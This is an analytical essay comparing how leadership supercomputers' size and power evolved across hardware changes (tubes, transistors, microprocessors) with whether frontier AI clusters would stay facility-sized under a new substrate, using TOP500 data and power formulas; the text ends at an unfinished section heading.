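# How the largest supercomputers kept their size and power through changes of hardware, and whether frontier AI would do the same

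## The question, the measures and the argument to be tested

Supercomputers are the fastest computers of their time. Scientists, weather services and weapons laboratories use them for calculations too large for ordinary machines. Since the 1940s their builders have moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, then to microprocessors, and then to accelerators, chips that do arithmetic in parallel for a general-purpose processor. Over the same period, a computer of a given speed has shrunk from a roomful of cabinets to something that fits in a pocket. The largest machines still fill a hall and now draw tens of megawatts of electricity.

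The Cray-1, the fastest computer in the world in 1978, cost $7 million, weighed 10,500 pounds (nearly five tonnes) and had a 115-kilowatt power supply, according to Longbottom's *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets*. Longbottom, who ran acceptance trials of supercomputers for the British government, later ran three benchmark programs of that era on newer devices. On these programs, a mid-priced phone from 2021 was 85, 16 and 82 times as fast as one processor of a 1985 Cray X-MP, the Cray-1's successor. By contrast, the Chinese machine LineShine, which took first place in the world ranking in June 2026 and kept it in November (TOP500, 2026), draws 42 megawatts, about 370 times the rating of the Cray-1's supply.

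AI may show the same contrast. *Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon) argues that generative AI has shifted the centre of advanced computing to the platforms of the largest cloud and AI companies. Those companies train frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, on AI clusters, which are groups of AI chips on one site, networked to train or run large models together. Companies now measure the planned power of such sites in gigawatts. A site of that size is hard to hide, and several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on inspectors being able to find a large training run by its building and power supply.

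A new kind of hardware might change that. The Belgian research institute imec is developing logic circuits made from superconductors, and imec (2026) describes the aim in its slides as "a data center in a shoebox". TechRadar's *Tech giant you've probably never heard of* reports the institute's claim that such a processor could be a hundred times as energy-efficient as today's best chips. If so, frontier AI might run on a machine that small, or its developers might fill a building with such machines.

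### Fixed capability and fixed rank

These two outcomes correspond to two ways of following computers through time. Fixed capability means tracking the size, power and price of a machine of a given speed over the years. Fixed rank means tracking the same measures for whichever machine holds a given place in the ranking, such as first in the world. Longbottom's phone comparison concerns fixed capability, and LineShine's 42 megawatts concerns fixed rank.

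Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, draw nearly the same distinction for AI. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same spending also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. This differs somewhat from fixed rank because it holds spending constant, while the spending of whoever is in first place can change a lot.

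The historical evidence comes from leadership supercomputers, the few fastest general-purpose scientific or military computers of their time. Governments have usually bought them. A hardware substrate is the kind of switching device and processor a computer uses, such as vacuum tubes, transistors or microprocessors.

### Measuring speed

Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal-point numbers that a machine performs per second. A megaflop/s is a million of these, a gigaflop/s a billion, a petaflop/s a million billion and an exaflop/s a billion billion. According to the chronology in *In pursuit of the Sun, from Jules Janssen to the present day* (2024), a work on solar research, the Cray-2 reached a gigaflop/s in 1985 and the American machine Frontier reached an exaflop/s in 2022, a billionfold gain in 37 years.

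A figure in FLOP/s means little without its precision, the number of bits the computer uses to hold each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Scientific simulation has traditionally used 64 bits. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s and has since moved partly to 8-bit. Shorter numbers take less memory and computation, so AI chips process far more of them per second. Precision can also reverse the ranking of two machines. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine leads El Capitan, the American machine in second place, by 2.2 exaflop/s to 1.8 in 64-bit arithmetic, but El Capitan leads by 16.7 to 7.9 on a companion test that allows mixed precision.

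The 64-bit figures are LINPACK scores, which measure the speed a machine sustains while running a program that solves a large system of linear equations. This speed is always below the machine's theoretical peak. LineShine reaches about 80 percent of its peak and El Capitan 64 percent. The TOP500 has listed the 500 highest submitted LINPACK scores twice a year since 1993. Submission is voluntary, so the list omits machines whose owners don't submit a score. This matters little for most government machines but a good deal for company ones.

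Scores from before the list need more care. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* puts the Cray-1 at 14 megaflop/s in 1977. Longbottom puts it at 27 and gives the hardware's theoretical maximum as 160. A claim about how many times faster a device is than a Cray-1 can therefore vary by a factor of about eleven, depending on which figure the writer used.

### Measuring power

Machine power is the electricity that the computer itself draws. Facility power also includes cooling, power conversion and the site's other loads. The average American household draws about 1.2 kilowatts, averaged over a year, so a megawatt is enough for about 800 households and a gigawatt for about 800,000. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. The Cray-1's supply would have served about 90 homes, while LineShine draws as much power as 34,000 homes.

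The TOP500 lists a machine's average power during the benchmark run, while figures for AI clusters often give the peak demand of the whole facility. Pilz and colleagues had to convert between the two for their dataset of AI supercomputers. Where they had both numbers for a machine, its peak was about 1.5 times its average. They also estimate that AI data centres in 2025 used about 1.1 watts in total for each watt that reached the computers. Multiplying LineShine's 42 megawatts by both factors gives roughly 70. Both factors are averages over many sites and could be well off for any single one, but without the conversion, LineShine's power would look about 40 percent lower than it should when compared with a facility's peak demand.

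### Two identities for power

Energy efficiency is speed divided by power, in FLOP/s per watt. Turning this round gives the first identity:

power = speed / energy efficiency

In 64-bit arithmetic, LineShine delivers 52 gigaflop/s per watt and El Capitan delivers 61. LineShine is 22 percent faster but draws 42 percent more power.

The second identity starts from money:

power = budget × watts per dollar

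The budget is the machine's purchase price, and watts per dollar is the machine's power divided by that price. If we take the Cray-1's supply rating as its power, the machine had about 0.016 watts per dollar, in 1978 dollars. Watts per dollar also equals speed per dollar divided by speed per watt, since the speed cancels. Both equations are true by definition.

Together they show what a change of substrate does to power. Write B for the budget, d for speed per dollar and η for speed per watt. The budget buys a speed of B × d, and by the first identity a machine of that speed draws

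P = B × d / η

Now let a new substrate arrive. The buyer's budget grows by a factor g, speed per dollar improves by a factor a, and speed per watt improves by a factor e. The new machine draws

(g × B) × (a × d) / (e × η) = (g × a / e) × P

So the new substrate multiplies speed by g × a and power by g × a / e. Power rises if g × a is larger than e and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose a machine costs $200 million, runs at one exaflop/s and draws 20 megawatts, and a new substrate gives ten times the speed per dollar (a = 10) and twenty times the speed per watt (e = 20). How much power a machine built on the new substrate would draw depends on the buyer.

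| What the buyer does | g | Price | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the old speed again | 0.1 | $20 million | 1 exaflop/s | 1 megawatt |
| Spends the same as before | 1 | $200 million | 10 exaflop/s | 10 megawatts |
| Spends twice as much | 2 | $400 million | 20 exaflop/s | 20 megawatts |

In the top row, capability is fixed, so power always falls by a factor of e. In the middle row, the buyer spends the same $200 million as before and puts the whole gain into speed. The new machine still draws half as much power as its predecessor, because efficiency improved more than price did. If the two factors were reversed, with a = 20 and e = 10, the same $200 million would buy a machine drawing 40 megawatts.

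The growth rates that Pilz and colleagues measured for the leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025 allow a rough check of the formula. Each year, hardware cost grew 1.9-fold (g) and speed at 16-bit precision grew 2.5-fold, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold (a). Speed per watt grew 1.34-fold (e). With these rates, the formula gives power growth of about 1.9-fold a year. The measured growth was 2.0-fold, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2. An exact match was unlikely because each rate comes from its own regression and most of the cost and power figures are estimates.

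None of this identifies a cause. The formula assumes that the buyer chooses the budget and that power follows from it, but a site may be able to supply only 20 megawatts, and then the budget has to fit the power available. Only the history of particular machines can show which of the two was the real constraint.

### The argument

The case for expecting frontier AI to stay large runs as follows.

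1. Each change of hardware substrate shrank the machine of fixed capability.
2. The largest machine of each period nevertheless stayed facility-sized.
3. It did so because buyers spent the gain on more speed.
4. Frontier AI developers would respond to a new substrate as those buyers did.
5. A new substrate would resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

Therefore, frontier AI would stay facility-sized if a new substrate replaced today's chips.

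"Facility-sized" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a machine is facility-sized if it needs its own room with dedicated power and cooling, so the Cray-1 at 115 kilowatts and LineShine at 42 megawatts both qualify. In the strong sense, a new machine must draw about as much power as the one it replaces, or more, so that g × a / e is near or above one. The difference matters to anyone trying to find AI clusters by their electricity use, because a hundred-kilowatt machine fits in an ordinary office building.

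Premises 1 to 3 are historical. Premise 1, that a machine of fixed capability shrank, requires only that e was well above one. Premise 2 is about the whole product g × a / e, and it could hold at one change of substrate and fail at another. Premise 3 gives the reason: buyers kept their budgets up and bought more speed, rather than buying the old speed for less. The middle row of the table shows that this behaviour does not guarantee the result in the strong sense. Speed per dollar must also improve about as much as speed per watt on the new substrate, or the budget must grow enough to make up the difference.

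Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has stated the premise about AI developers directly. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that efficiency gains typically lead companies to spend more on training, not less, because a more intelligent system is worth so much. The savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by a company's finances. Amodei counts new generations of hardware among the sources of such gains, though he presumably had in mind the next generation of the same kind of chip. His essay also argues for restricting chip sales to China, and that case is easier to make if developers always want more chips. Pilz and colleagues describe a condition under which developers might behave differently. Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been over 99 percent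 accurate since the early 2000s. Near such a ceiling, extra computing improves performance very little, so a leading developer has less reason to use its efficiency gains for more computing.

Premise 5 is the hardest to make precise, because "the ways that matter" has to cover at least a and e. Imec's hundredfold claim covers only e. If superconducting chips cost as much per unit of speed as today's (a = 1), a developer with an unchanged budget would get the same speed from a hundredth of the power. If they were also a hundred times cheaper per unit of speed, the same budget would buy a hundred times the speed, and the power would not change. Superconducting circuits also need refrigeration to near absolute zero, so the gap between machine power and facility power could be much wider than the tenth or so that Pilz and colleagues estimate for present AI data centres.

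## Fixed capability: how long a top machine's speed takes to reach a desk and a phone

Premise 1 is that each change of hardware shrank the machine needed for a fixed capability. Nobody seriously disputes the direction. How fast the machine shrank is less settled, and the answer depends on whether "shrank" means to a few cabinets in a machine room, a box under a desk or a device that fits in a pocket.

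### Bell's law

Gordon Bell, a computer designer who later worked at Microsoft Research, sorted computers into classes by price. In *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, Bell (2008) argues that designers can use better components to make the next model faster at the same price, or to build the smallest useful computer and sell it for much less. Both happen at once, and about every ten years the cheaper machines form a new class, as minicomputers, personal computers and phones did. Supercomputers follow a separate path, with builders competing to make the largest machine of the day. Since the mid-1990s they have done so by joining microprocessors into clusters, and Bell thinks only the customer's budget limits a cluster's size.

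The PDP-8 minicomputer is a small example of a machine whose capability stayed fixed while its hardware changed. Digital Equipment Corporation introduced it in 1965 for $18,000 and built it from individual transistors. Engineers later produced about a dozen versions of the same design, each aimed at the lowest cost, and from 1975 the processor fit on one chip.

Most buyers still took the extra speed. Bell (2007), in a draft of the same article, explains why with a short calculation. Suppose a computer has a speed of 4 and a price of 1, and staff, software and everything else cost another 3. Speed divided by total cost is then 4/4, or 1. Doubling the speed at the same price raises this to 8/4, or 2. Cutting the price by a quarter at the old speed raises it only to 4/3.75, or about 1.07, and even a free computer with the old speed would give only 4/3, or about 1.33.

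This depends on the other costs staying at 3. If they fell in proportion to the price, a half-price machine would give 4/2, as good as doubling the speed. Fixed costs are a reasonable assumption for an office, where data and software are worth far more than the hardware. They are less reasonable for a supercomputer, because a smaller machine also needs less electricity, cooling and floor space. So the calculation better explains why a desktop computer kept its price than why a weapons laboratory kept buying machines that filled a hall.

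### From first place to No. 500

The TOP500 gives the cleanest measure of the lag because every machine on it runs the same test. The table lists five machines that once ranked first and, for each, the date by which even No. 500 had a higher score. A teraflop/s is a thousand gigaflop/s.

| Machine | Took first place | LINPACK score | No. 500 was faster by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | June 2001 | 8 years |
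| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.07 teraflop/s | June 2005 | 8 years |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03 petaflop/s | November 2019 | 11 years |
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 2.57 petaflop/s | June 2026 | about 15 years |
| K computer | June 2011 | 8.16 petaflop/s | not yet | over 15 years |

The lag has roughly doubled and is still growing. *All-CPU Architecture: China's LineShine Again First in the World* (Weng, 2026), a news report in Chinese, puts No. 500 at 2.66 petaflop/s in June 2026 and 2.86 in November. That is about a third of the K computer's speed in 2011. China's Tianhe-2, which MathWorks puts at almost 34 petaflop/s in 2013, would still have ranked above No. 85 in June 2026.

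The lag depends on how far first place is ahead and on how fast No. 500 improves. If first place is R times as fast as No. 500, and the speed of No. 500 grows by a factor k each year, then

lag = ln R / ln k

Between 2001 and 2005 the score of No. 500 about doubled each year (k = 2). Since 2019 it has grown by about 15 percent a year (k = 1.15). LineShine is about 770 times as fast as the current No. 500, which would match it in under ten years at the earlier rate but would take nearly fifty at the recent one. Fifty years is not a serious forecast, but the comparison shows that the wait has grown mostly because speeds at the bottom of the list are rising more slowly.

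Some of that slow growth is technical. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, date a clear break in the list's growth to the second half of 2013. But some of it reflects who buys the machines and who submits them to the list, since many company machines never appear there. Benhari and colleagues also found that 80 percent of listed systems dropped off within two years and that the average stay was 1.4 years. In November 2026, however, only 27 of the 500 systems were new, the fewest ever, and at that rate replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. The list's organisers, cited by Weng, think new hardware is going into large AI clusters instead. The lag to No. 500 therefore probably overstates how much the technology has slowed.

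Power is a more direct test of premise 1. KAIROS, a machine at the University of Toulouse, was No. 446 on the June 2026 TOP500 list and the most energy-efficient machine on it. The list gives its speed as 3.05 petaflop/s and its power as 46 kilowatts. Roadrunner had a third of that speed and drew more than two megawatts. Power per unit of speed fell by a factor of about 150 in the 17 years between them. A machine of fixed capability can therefore keep shrinking even though the lag has doubled.

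### From first place to a desk

A desktop machine has to run from a wall socket, which supplies two or three kilowatts at most. Dongarra and Luszczek (2012), in *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*, list the speed and power of several processors from around 2010. A ten-core Intel server chip is rated at 96 gigaflop/s and 130 watts, and an AMD graphics card for computing at 528 gigaflop/s and 225 watts. These are theoretical peaks, but both are well above the score of the CM-5, the top machine of 1993. So a single processor had matched the CM-5's speed within about 18 years.

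ASCI Red's speed took slightly less time to reach a desk. In November 2011 Intel demonstrated an accelerator chip that sustained one teraflop/s in 64-bit matrix multiplication, and cards of that speed went on sale a year later, 15 years after ASCI Red took first place. Roadrunner's speed has not reached a desk after 18 years. A machine that matched Roadrunner's LINPACK score at KAIROS's efficiency would need about 15 kilowatts, several times what a wall socket can supply. The lag in reaching a desk has therefore lengthened too, and missing submissions to a list cannot be the reason.

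Cards for home computers are further behind. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, has a peak of about 105 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic but only a 64th of that, 1.6 teraflop/s, in 64-bit. Its 64-bit speed roughly matches that of ASCI Red 28 years earlier. The lag is partly Nvidia's decision about what customers will pay for, since games have almost no use for 64-bit numbers and Nvidia gives them very little of the chip.

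### From first place to a tablet

In 2011 Jack Dongarra, one of the creators of LINPACK, ran the benchmark on an iPad 2. His employer, the University of Tennessee, reported that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2. Dongarra estimated its speed at 1.5 to 1.65 gigaflop/s, according to insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011), though his group had so far tested only one of its two processor cores. The eight-processor Cray-2 was the fastest computer in the world in 1985, so the lag was 26 years, or somewhat more because the tablet matched only the smaller version.

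AppAdvice's *26 Years Later, iPad 2 Mirrors Cray's Glory Days* (2011) quotes a further comparison from the New York Times, that the iPad 2 would have stayed on the list of the fastest supercomputers through 1994. A speed close to the best of 1985 therefore fell off the list after about ten years and took about sixteen more to reach a tablet.

The measurement took a lot of programming. Apple's mathematics library did not work for the purpose. Dongarra and Luszczek used small test programs to work out details of the tablet's memory system, then wrote Python software that generated the innermost loops in assembly, the processor's low-level language. They also reorganised the calculation so that both cores could share it. An ordinary program would have run much more slowly on the same tablet. The tablet's type of processor was also the most efficient device in their comparison, with 2 gigaflop/s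 from half a watt.

If ASCI Red's speed had also taken 26 years, it would have reached a tablet in 2023. It is hard to tell whether it did, because the teraflop/s figures that phone and tablet makers advertise are for graphics processors working with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers.

### When equal speed is not equal capability

The confusion over precision is worst for AI hardware. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop box, cost $4,699 in April 2026 according to *OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on running AI models on personal devices. Nvidia advertises it at one petaflop/s, about the speed of Roadrunner, but Roadrunner's figure was for 64-bit arithmetic and the Spark's is for a 4-bit format with only fifteen distinct values before scaling. The Spark's rating also assumes that the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve a zero, so the rate without skipping is half as high. The box has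 a 240-watt power supply. At the efficiency of KAIROS, a 64-bit petaflop/s takes about sixty times that much power.

Short number formats can still replace long ones in some calculations. In the TOP500's mixed-precision test, a machine solves a system of linear equations mostly in short formats and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. CHIE-4, an AI machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, scored 24 times as high on this test as on LINPACK, while LineShine scored only 3.6 times as high. Whether two machines have the same capability therefore depends on the task.

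Memory also limits the size of problem a machine can solve. LINPACK has to hold a full table of coefficients, which takes 8n² bytes for n equations in 64-bit numbers. The original benchmark of the 1970s used 100 equations, or 80 kilobytes. LineShine's run used 37.6 million, according to list data from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), which took about 11 petabytes. The iPad 2 had 512 megabytes of memory and the Cray-2 up to 2 gigabytes, so the tablet could have held at most about 8,000 equations and the Cray about 16,000. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, while ASCI Red had more than half a terabyte. In both pairs, the small device matched the older machine's arithmetic speed but had too little memory for the largest problems that machine could run.

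Many scientific programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so their speed depends heavily on bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The TOP500's HPCG benchmark imitates such programs. LineShine reaches 22 petaflop/s on it, one percent of its LINPACK score. Japan's Fugaku, installed in 2020, has a fifth of LineShine's LINPACK score but nearly three quarters of its HPCG score. For these programs, the top machine has improved much less in six years than LINPACK scores suggest, and lags based on LINPACK probably understate how long small devices take to catch up.

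### How soon frontier AI runs on a gaming card

AI has its own, much shorter lag. In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the performance of the best AI models takes 6 to 12 months to become available on a single gaming card. The card at that time was an RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

Somala and Emberson first estimated how large a language model the card's memory can hold. They assumed that users compress each parameter, a number that training adjusts, to about half a byte. With room left for the text in use and for other software, an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, and its predecessor, the RTX 4090, about 27 billion. Longer texts leave less room for the model. Somala and Emberson then took the best downloadable models within those limits, fitted a trend line to their scores over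 time, and measured how far it lagged behind the trend for the best models of any size. The average lag was about 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, 6 on a composite index and 12 on a ranking based on users' preferences. They caution that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI has since updated a related figure, finding that downloadable models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. For skill at cyberattack and defence, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many of these models are far too large for a gaming card, so the newer figures do not replace the 2025 estimate.

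These lags are not comparable with the 15 years that ASCI Red's speed took to reach a single card. A LINPACK lag measures how long hardware takes to reach the same speed on the same calculation. Epoch AI's lag measures the time taken to match a test score, so better training methods shorten it too. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, slightly outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on a science test and in users' preferences one year after that version came out. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If that figure is right, the model needed to reach that level became 67 times smaller in a year. By comparison, the memory of Nvidia's top gaming card grew by only a third in the more than two years between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090.

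Other measurements mix hardware and methods in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes the fall to market forces, better hardware and better algorithms. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared frontier models with models small enough to run on personal devices. The small models' answers were at least as good in 23 percent of cases in 2023 and 71 percent in 2025. The comparison used single questions, not the long tasks that companies now give AI agents.

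The gaming card also only runs Gemma 2, which Google trained on a large cluster. Epoch AI lists distillation as one reason for the short lag. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so they need a trained large model first.

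## Vacuum tubes to transistors: the change after which the largest machines drew less power

Premise 2 is that the largest machine of each period stayed facility-sized, and the earliest change of hardware is the hardest case for it. In 1958 the largest computer installation had about 50,000 vacuum tubes and drew between 750 kilowatts and a megawatt, excluding cooling. Stretch, the fastest transistor machine of 1961, drew roughly a tenth of that. Nearly forty years passed before a leadership supercomputer again drew as much power as the 1958 installation.

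The main record of these machines is a series of surveys that Martin Weik compiled at the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL). The third survey, BRL (1961), describes 222 types of American computer. Manufacturers and users both supplied data, so one machine often has several figures, which don't always agree. Weik warned that errors were unavoidable in a work of that size.

### Why a tube draws power when idle

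In a vacuum tube, electrons cross an evacuated bulb from a hot electrode, the cathode, to a second electrode, the anode. A negative voltage on a wire grid between the two electrodes repels the electrons and stops the current, so the tube can act as a switch.

The cathode has to be hot because electrons can't otherwise escape from its surface. Richardson's equation gives the current that leaves each unit of area:

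J = A × T² × e^(−W / kT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, W is the energy an electron needs to escape, k is Boltzmann's constant and A is a constant of the material. For a typical oxide-coated cathode, W is about 1.2 electron-volts and the working temperature is about 1,000 kelvin, or a little over 700 °C. At room temperature the equation gives a current about a million billion times smaller, so the tube doesn't work unless its cathode is heated.

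A small electric heater keeps the cathode hot and typically draws two to four watts, whether or not the tube is switching. The machine can't turn the heater off between operations, because a cathode needs many seconds to warm up and the tube may have to switch within a microsecond. The current through the tube and losses in the power supplies add to the power used.

A transistor needs no heater because it controls current inside a solid semiconductor, where some charges are free to move at room temperature. Transistor circuits of the 1950s also drew power when idle, but usually only milliwatts per transistor.

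BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961) gives about 6,000 transistors per kilowatt for a sample of transistor machines, or a sixth of a watt per transistor, including its share of the rest of the machine. The figure for tubes is almost certainly about 70 per kilowatt. The online text has 710, probably because of a scanning error, but that would allow each tube only 1.4 watts, less than most tube heaters drew on their own, and several machines in the survey work out at 60 to 70 tubes per kilowatt. At 70 per kilowatt, a tube and its share of the machine drew about 14 watts, some 85 times as much as a transistor. The power drawn by whole machines fell by a smaller factor, because designers used many more transistors than they had tubes.

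### ENIAC and the price of 17,500 tubes

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC, the first large general-purpose electronic computer, for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory (BRL) in 1945. It had about 17,500 tubes, weighed 30 tons and covered 1,800 square feet (170 square metres). It cost about $487,000 and could do 5,000 additions a second. It used thousands of its tubes just to store twenty ten-digit numbers.

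ENIAC drew about 150 kilowatts, of which the tubes' heaters used around 80 and the cooling fans another 20. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so adding tubes meant adding cooling, and both took up more floor space.

The number of tubes also determined how often the machine broke down. If each tube fails on average once in L hours and a machine has N tubes, some tube fails about every L / N hours. ENIAC lost a tube roughly every two days, or one failure per tube in about 96 years. The tubes were very reliable, yet the machine still stopped several times a week. Many tubes failed while warming up or cooling down, so the operators left ENIAC on day and night, and it drew nearly as much power when idle as when busy.

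### How much power SAGE used

The AN/FSQ-7 was the computer of SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), the US Air Force's system for detecting and intercepting Soviet bombers. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959) describes how the computer matched readings from radar stations against flight plans to pick out unidentified aircraft. The computer then guided interceptors for the middle part of their flight and helped them back to base.

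Each SAGE direction centre had two of these computers. One did the work while the other stood by, and switching between them took a couple of seconds, according to a SAGE veteran's account on SMECC, a museum's website. Tubes failed too often for one machine to work around the clock, as an air-defence centre had to, so the Air Force paid for a second, which doubled the power draw without adding any speed. An AN/FSQ-7 at the System Development Corporation (SDC), the company that wrote SAGE's programs, ran for an average of only 13 hours between errors.

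BRL's *Computing System Descriptions* (1961) gives IBM's figures for a pair of the computers, which had 50,000 tubes, weighed 275 tons and occupied a room 150 feet square, or about 2,100 square metres. The displays needed another 35,000 square feet. One addition took 12 microseconds, so the active computer could do about 83,000 a second, each on two 16-bit numbers at once. The computer had no built-in floating-point arithmetic, so it has no true rating in FLOP/s.

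The entry lists no price. By BRL's rule of thumb for large tube machines, about $200 per tube, a pair would have cost $10 million. This is only a rough guide, since military specifications and more than a hundred display consoles could have raised the price a good deal.

O'Reilly's *Power supply*, a chapter from a book on the AN/FSQ-7, says that a whole installation needed about 3,000 kilowatts, of which 1,000 went to the pair of computers and their associated equipment and 2,000 to lighting and air conditioning. Popular accounts often give the full 3 megawatts as the power drawn by the AN/FSQ-7 itself. The veteran's account agrees with the breakdown, describing separate air conditioning and a power plant that generated "a million watts for the computers". IBM's figure in the BRL survey is lower, at 750 kilowatts for the pair, perhaps because it covers less of the associated equipment.

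The one exception is SDC's entry, which lists 1,500 kilowatts for its installation in Santa Monica. The installation weighed 113 tons, so it was probably a single computer. The 1,500 kilowatts is probably the capacity of the electrical supply, since it is a round number and SDC described its figures as approximate.

The 3 megawatts are therefore facility power for the whole building. Machine power was 0.75 to 1 megawatt for the pair, and about half of that for the one computer doing the work. Facility power was three times machine power, compared with about 1.1 times in the AI data centres of 2025. Some of that difference arises because the 2,000 kilowatts also lit and cooled a windowless command post full of people. Each centre had its own powerhouse next door, because a power cut could wreck tubes throughout the machine.

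### The same computer with transistors

Two IBM machines give the cleanest comparison of tubes and transistors. IBM delivered the 709, its last large scientific computer with tubes, in 1958. The 7090 followed at the end of 1959, with largely the same instructions but transistors instead of tubes.

BRL's *IBM 709* (1961) gives the price of an average 709 as $2.63 million and up, and the monthly rent as $55,200. IBM listed the machine's load on the supply as 125 kilovolt-amperes, which would be about 88 kilowatts at the power factor of about 0.7 that many users reported. Eleven sites reported plausible figures in kilowatts, from 70 at a naval test station to 212 at SDC, with a median of 104. The spread is wide because customers attached different numbers of tape drives and printers.

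IBM (1959), in its announcement of the 7090, promised at least five times the speed of the 709, and a later manual says about six. The announcement also says that transistors cut the power and air conditioning the system needed by as much as 70 percent. A typical 7090 sold for about $2.9 million. Taking the sixfold speed and the full 70 percent, the terms of the power formula are:

- budget: g = 2.9 / 2.63 = 1.1
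- speed per dollar: a = 6 / 1.1 = 5.4
- speed per watt: e = 6 / 0.3 = 20

So g × a / e = 1.1 × 5.4 / 20 = 0.3. The product only restates the 70 percent power cut used in the calculation, but the factors show that speed per watt improved nearly four times as much as speed per dollar. To use as much power as before, a customer would have had to buy more than three 7090s, for nearly $10 million.

"As much as 70 percent" is a sales claim that gives an upper limit, and many sites probably saved less. Even if the 7090 had cut power use by only half, e would have been 12, still more than twice a.

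### Stretch and the CDC 6600

IBM sold the 7090 commercially in large numbers. It built Stretch, also called the IBM 7030, for the most demanding users. According to IBM's own history, the goal was a computer a hundred times as fast as the IBM 704, the 709's predecessor. IBM shipped the first Stretch in April 1961 to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. *Most Powerful Computer in the World* (1961), IBM's press release, puts Stretch's speed at more than thirty billion multiplications a day, or about 350,000 a second.

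Stretch had about 169,000 transistors and drew around 100 kilowatts, about as much as a typical 709. It reached only about a third of its target speed, and IBM cut its price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million and stopped taking orders.

The CDC 6600, which Seymour Cray designed at Control Data Corporation, became the fastest computer in 1964. *A Fourth Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (Weik, 1964) lists it among 112 machines developed since 1961. It had about 400,000 silicon transistors and could reach about three megaflop/s. The usual figure for its power is 30 kilowatts, which probably covers the main cabinet without disks, tape drives and printers. The complete system would have drawn more, but far less than an AN/FSQ-7.

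### The transistor machine that was to replace SAGE's

The Air Force also planned the AN/FSQ-32, a transistor successor to the AN/FSQ-7. Comparing the two is especially useful because the customer and the task stayed the same.

BRL lists the AN/FSQ-32 with 201,000 transistors and a machine power of 107 kilowatts in its initial form or 203 fully expanded. It took 2.5 microseconds to do an addition, compared with 12 for the AN/FSQ-7, and its numbers were 48 bits long instead of 16. The Air Force estimated its overall computing capability at seven times that of the AN/FSQ-7. If one AN/FSQ-7 drew half of IBM's figure of 750 kilowatts, energy efficiency improved by a factor of 13 to 25. The factor of 20 for the 7090 is in the same range. The AN/FSQ-32's power figures may leave out some of the display equipment, so its true advantage could be smaller.

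Fully expanded, the AN/FSQ-32 still weighed 91 tons, compared with 113 for SDC's AN/FSQ-7. BRL also lists about 345 kilowatts for air conditioning, considerably more than the computer drew.

Air Force planners wanted twelve or thirteen of these machines, most of them in underground bunkers called Super Combat Centers. In December 1959 the Pentagon stopped production, and by March 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved cancelling the whole programme, for reasons unrelated to the computer itself. A presidential committee had concluded that engineers might be able to protect the bunkers against a nuclear attack, but that the communication lines to them would remain very vulnerable. The Defense Department was also cutting its spending on SAGE.

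One bunker in Canada went ahead and received a vacuum-tube AN/FSQ-7 when the bunker was finished in 1963. For backup, the Air Force put smaller transistor computers at its radar stations. The AN/FSQ-32 prototype went to SDC, where researchers used it for early work on letting several people share one computer.

The fall in power applies only to newly built machines. The last AN/FSQ-7s, which used vacuum tubes, ran until 1983, so a search in the 1970s for the computers that used the most electricity would still have found tube machines.

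The table compares the machines. Speeds are in additions per second, which is only a rough measure because the machines worked with numbers of different lengths.

| Machine | Year | Built from | Additions per second | Machine power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1945 | 17,500 tubes | 5,000 | 150 kW | $0.5 million |
| AN/FSQ-7 (pair) | 1958 | 50,000 tubes | 83,000 | 750 to 1,000 kW | perhaps $10 million |
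| IBM 709 | 1958 | tubes | 42,000 | about 100 kW | $2.6 million |
| IBM 7090 | 1959 | transistors | 230,000 | about 30 kW | $2.9 million |
| AN/FSQ-32 | 1960, prototype | 201,000 transistors | 400,000 | 107 to 203 kW | unknown |
| IBM Stretch | 1961 | 169,000 transistors | 700,000 | about 100 kW | $7.8 million |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 400,000 transistors | 2.5 million | about 30 kW (main cabinet) | several million dollars |

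### When the power came back

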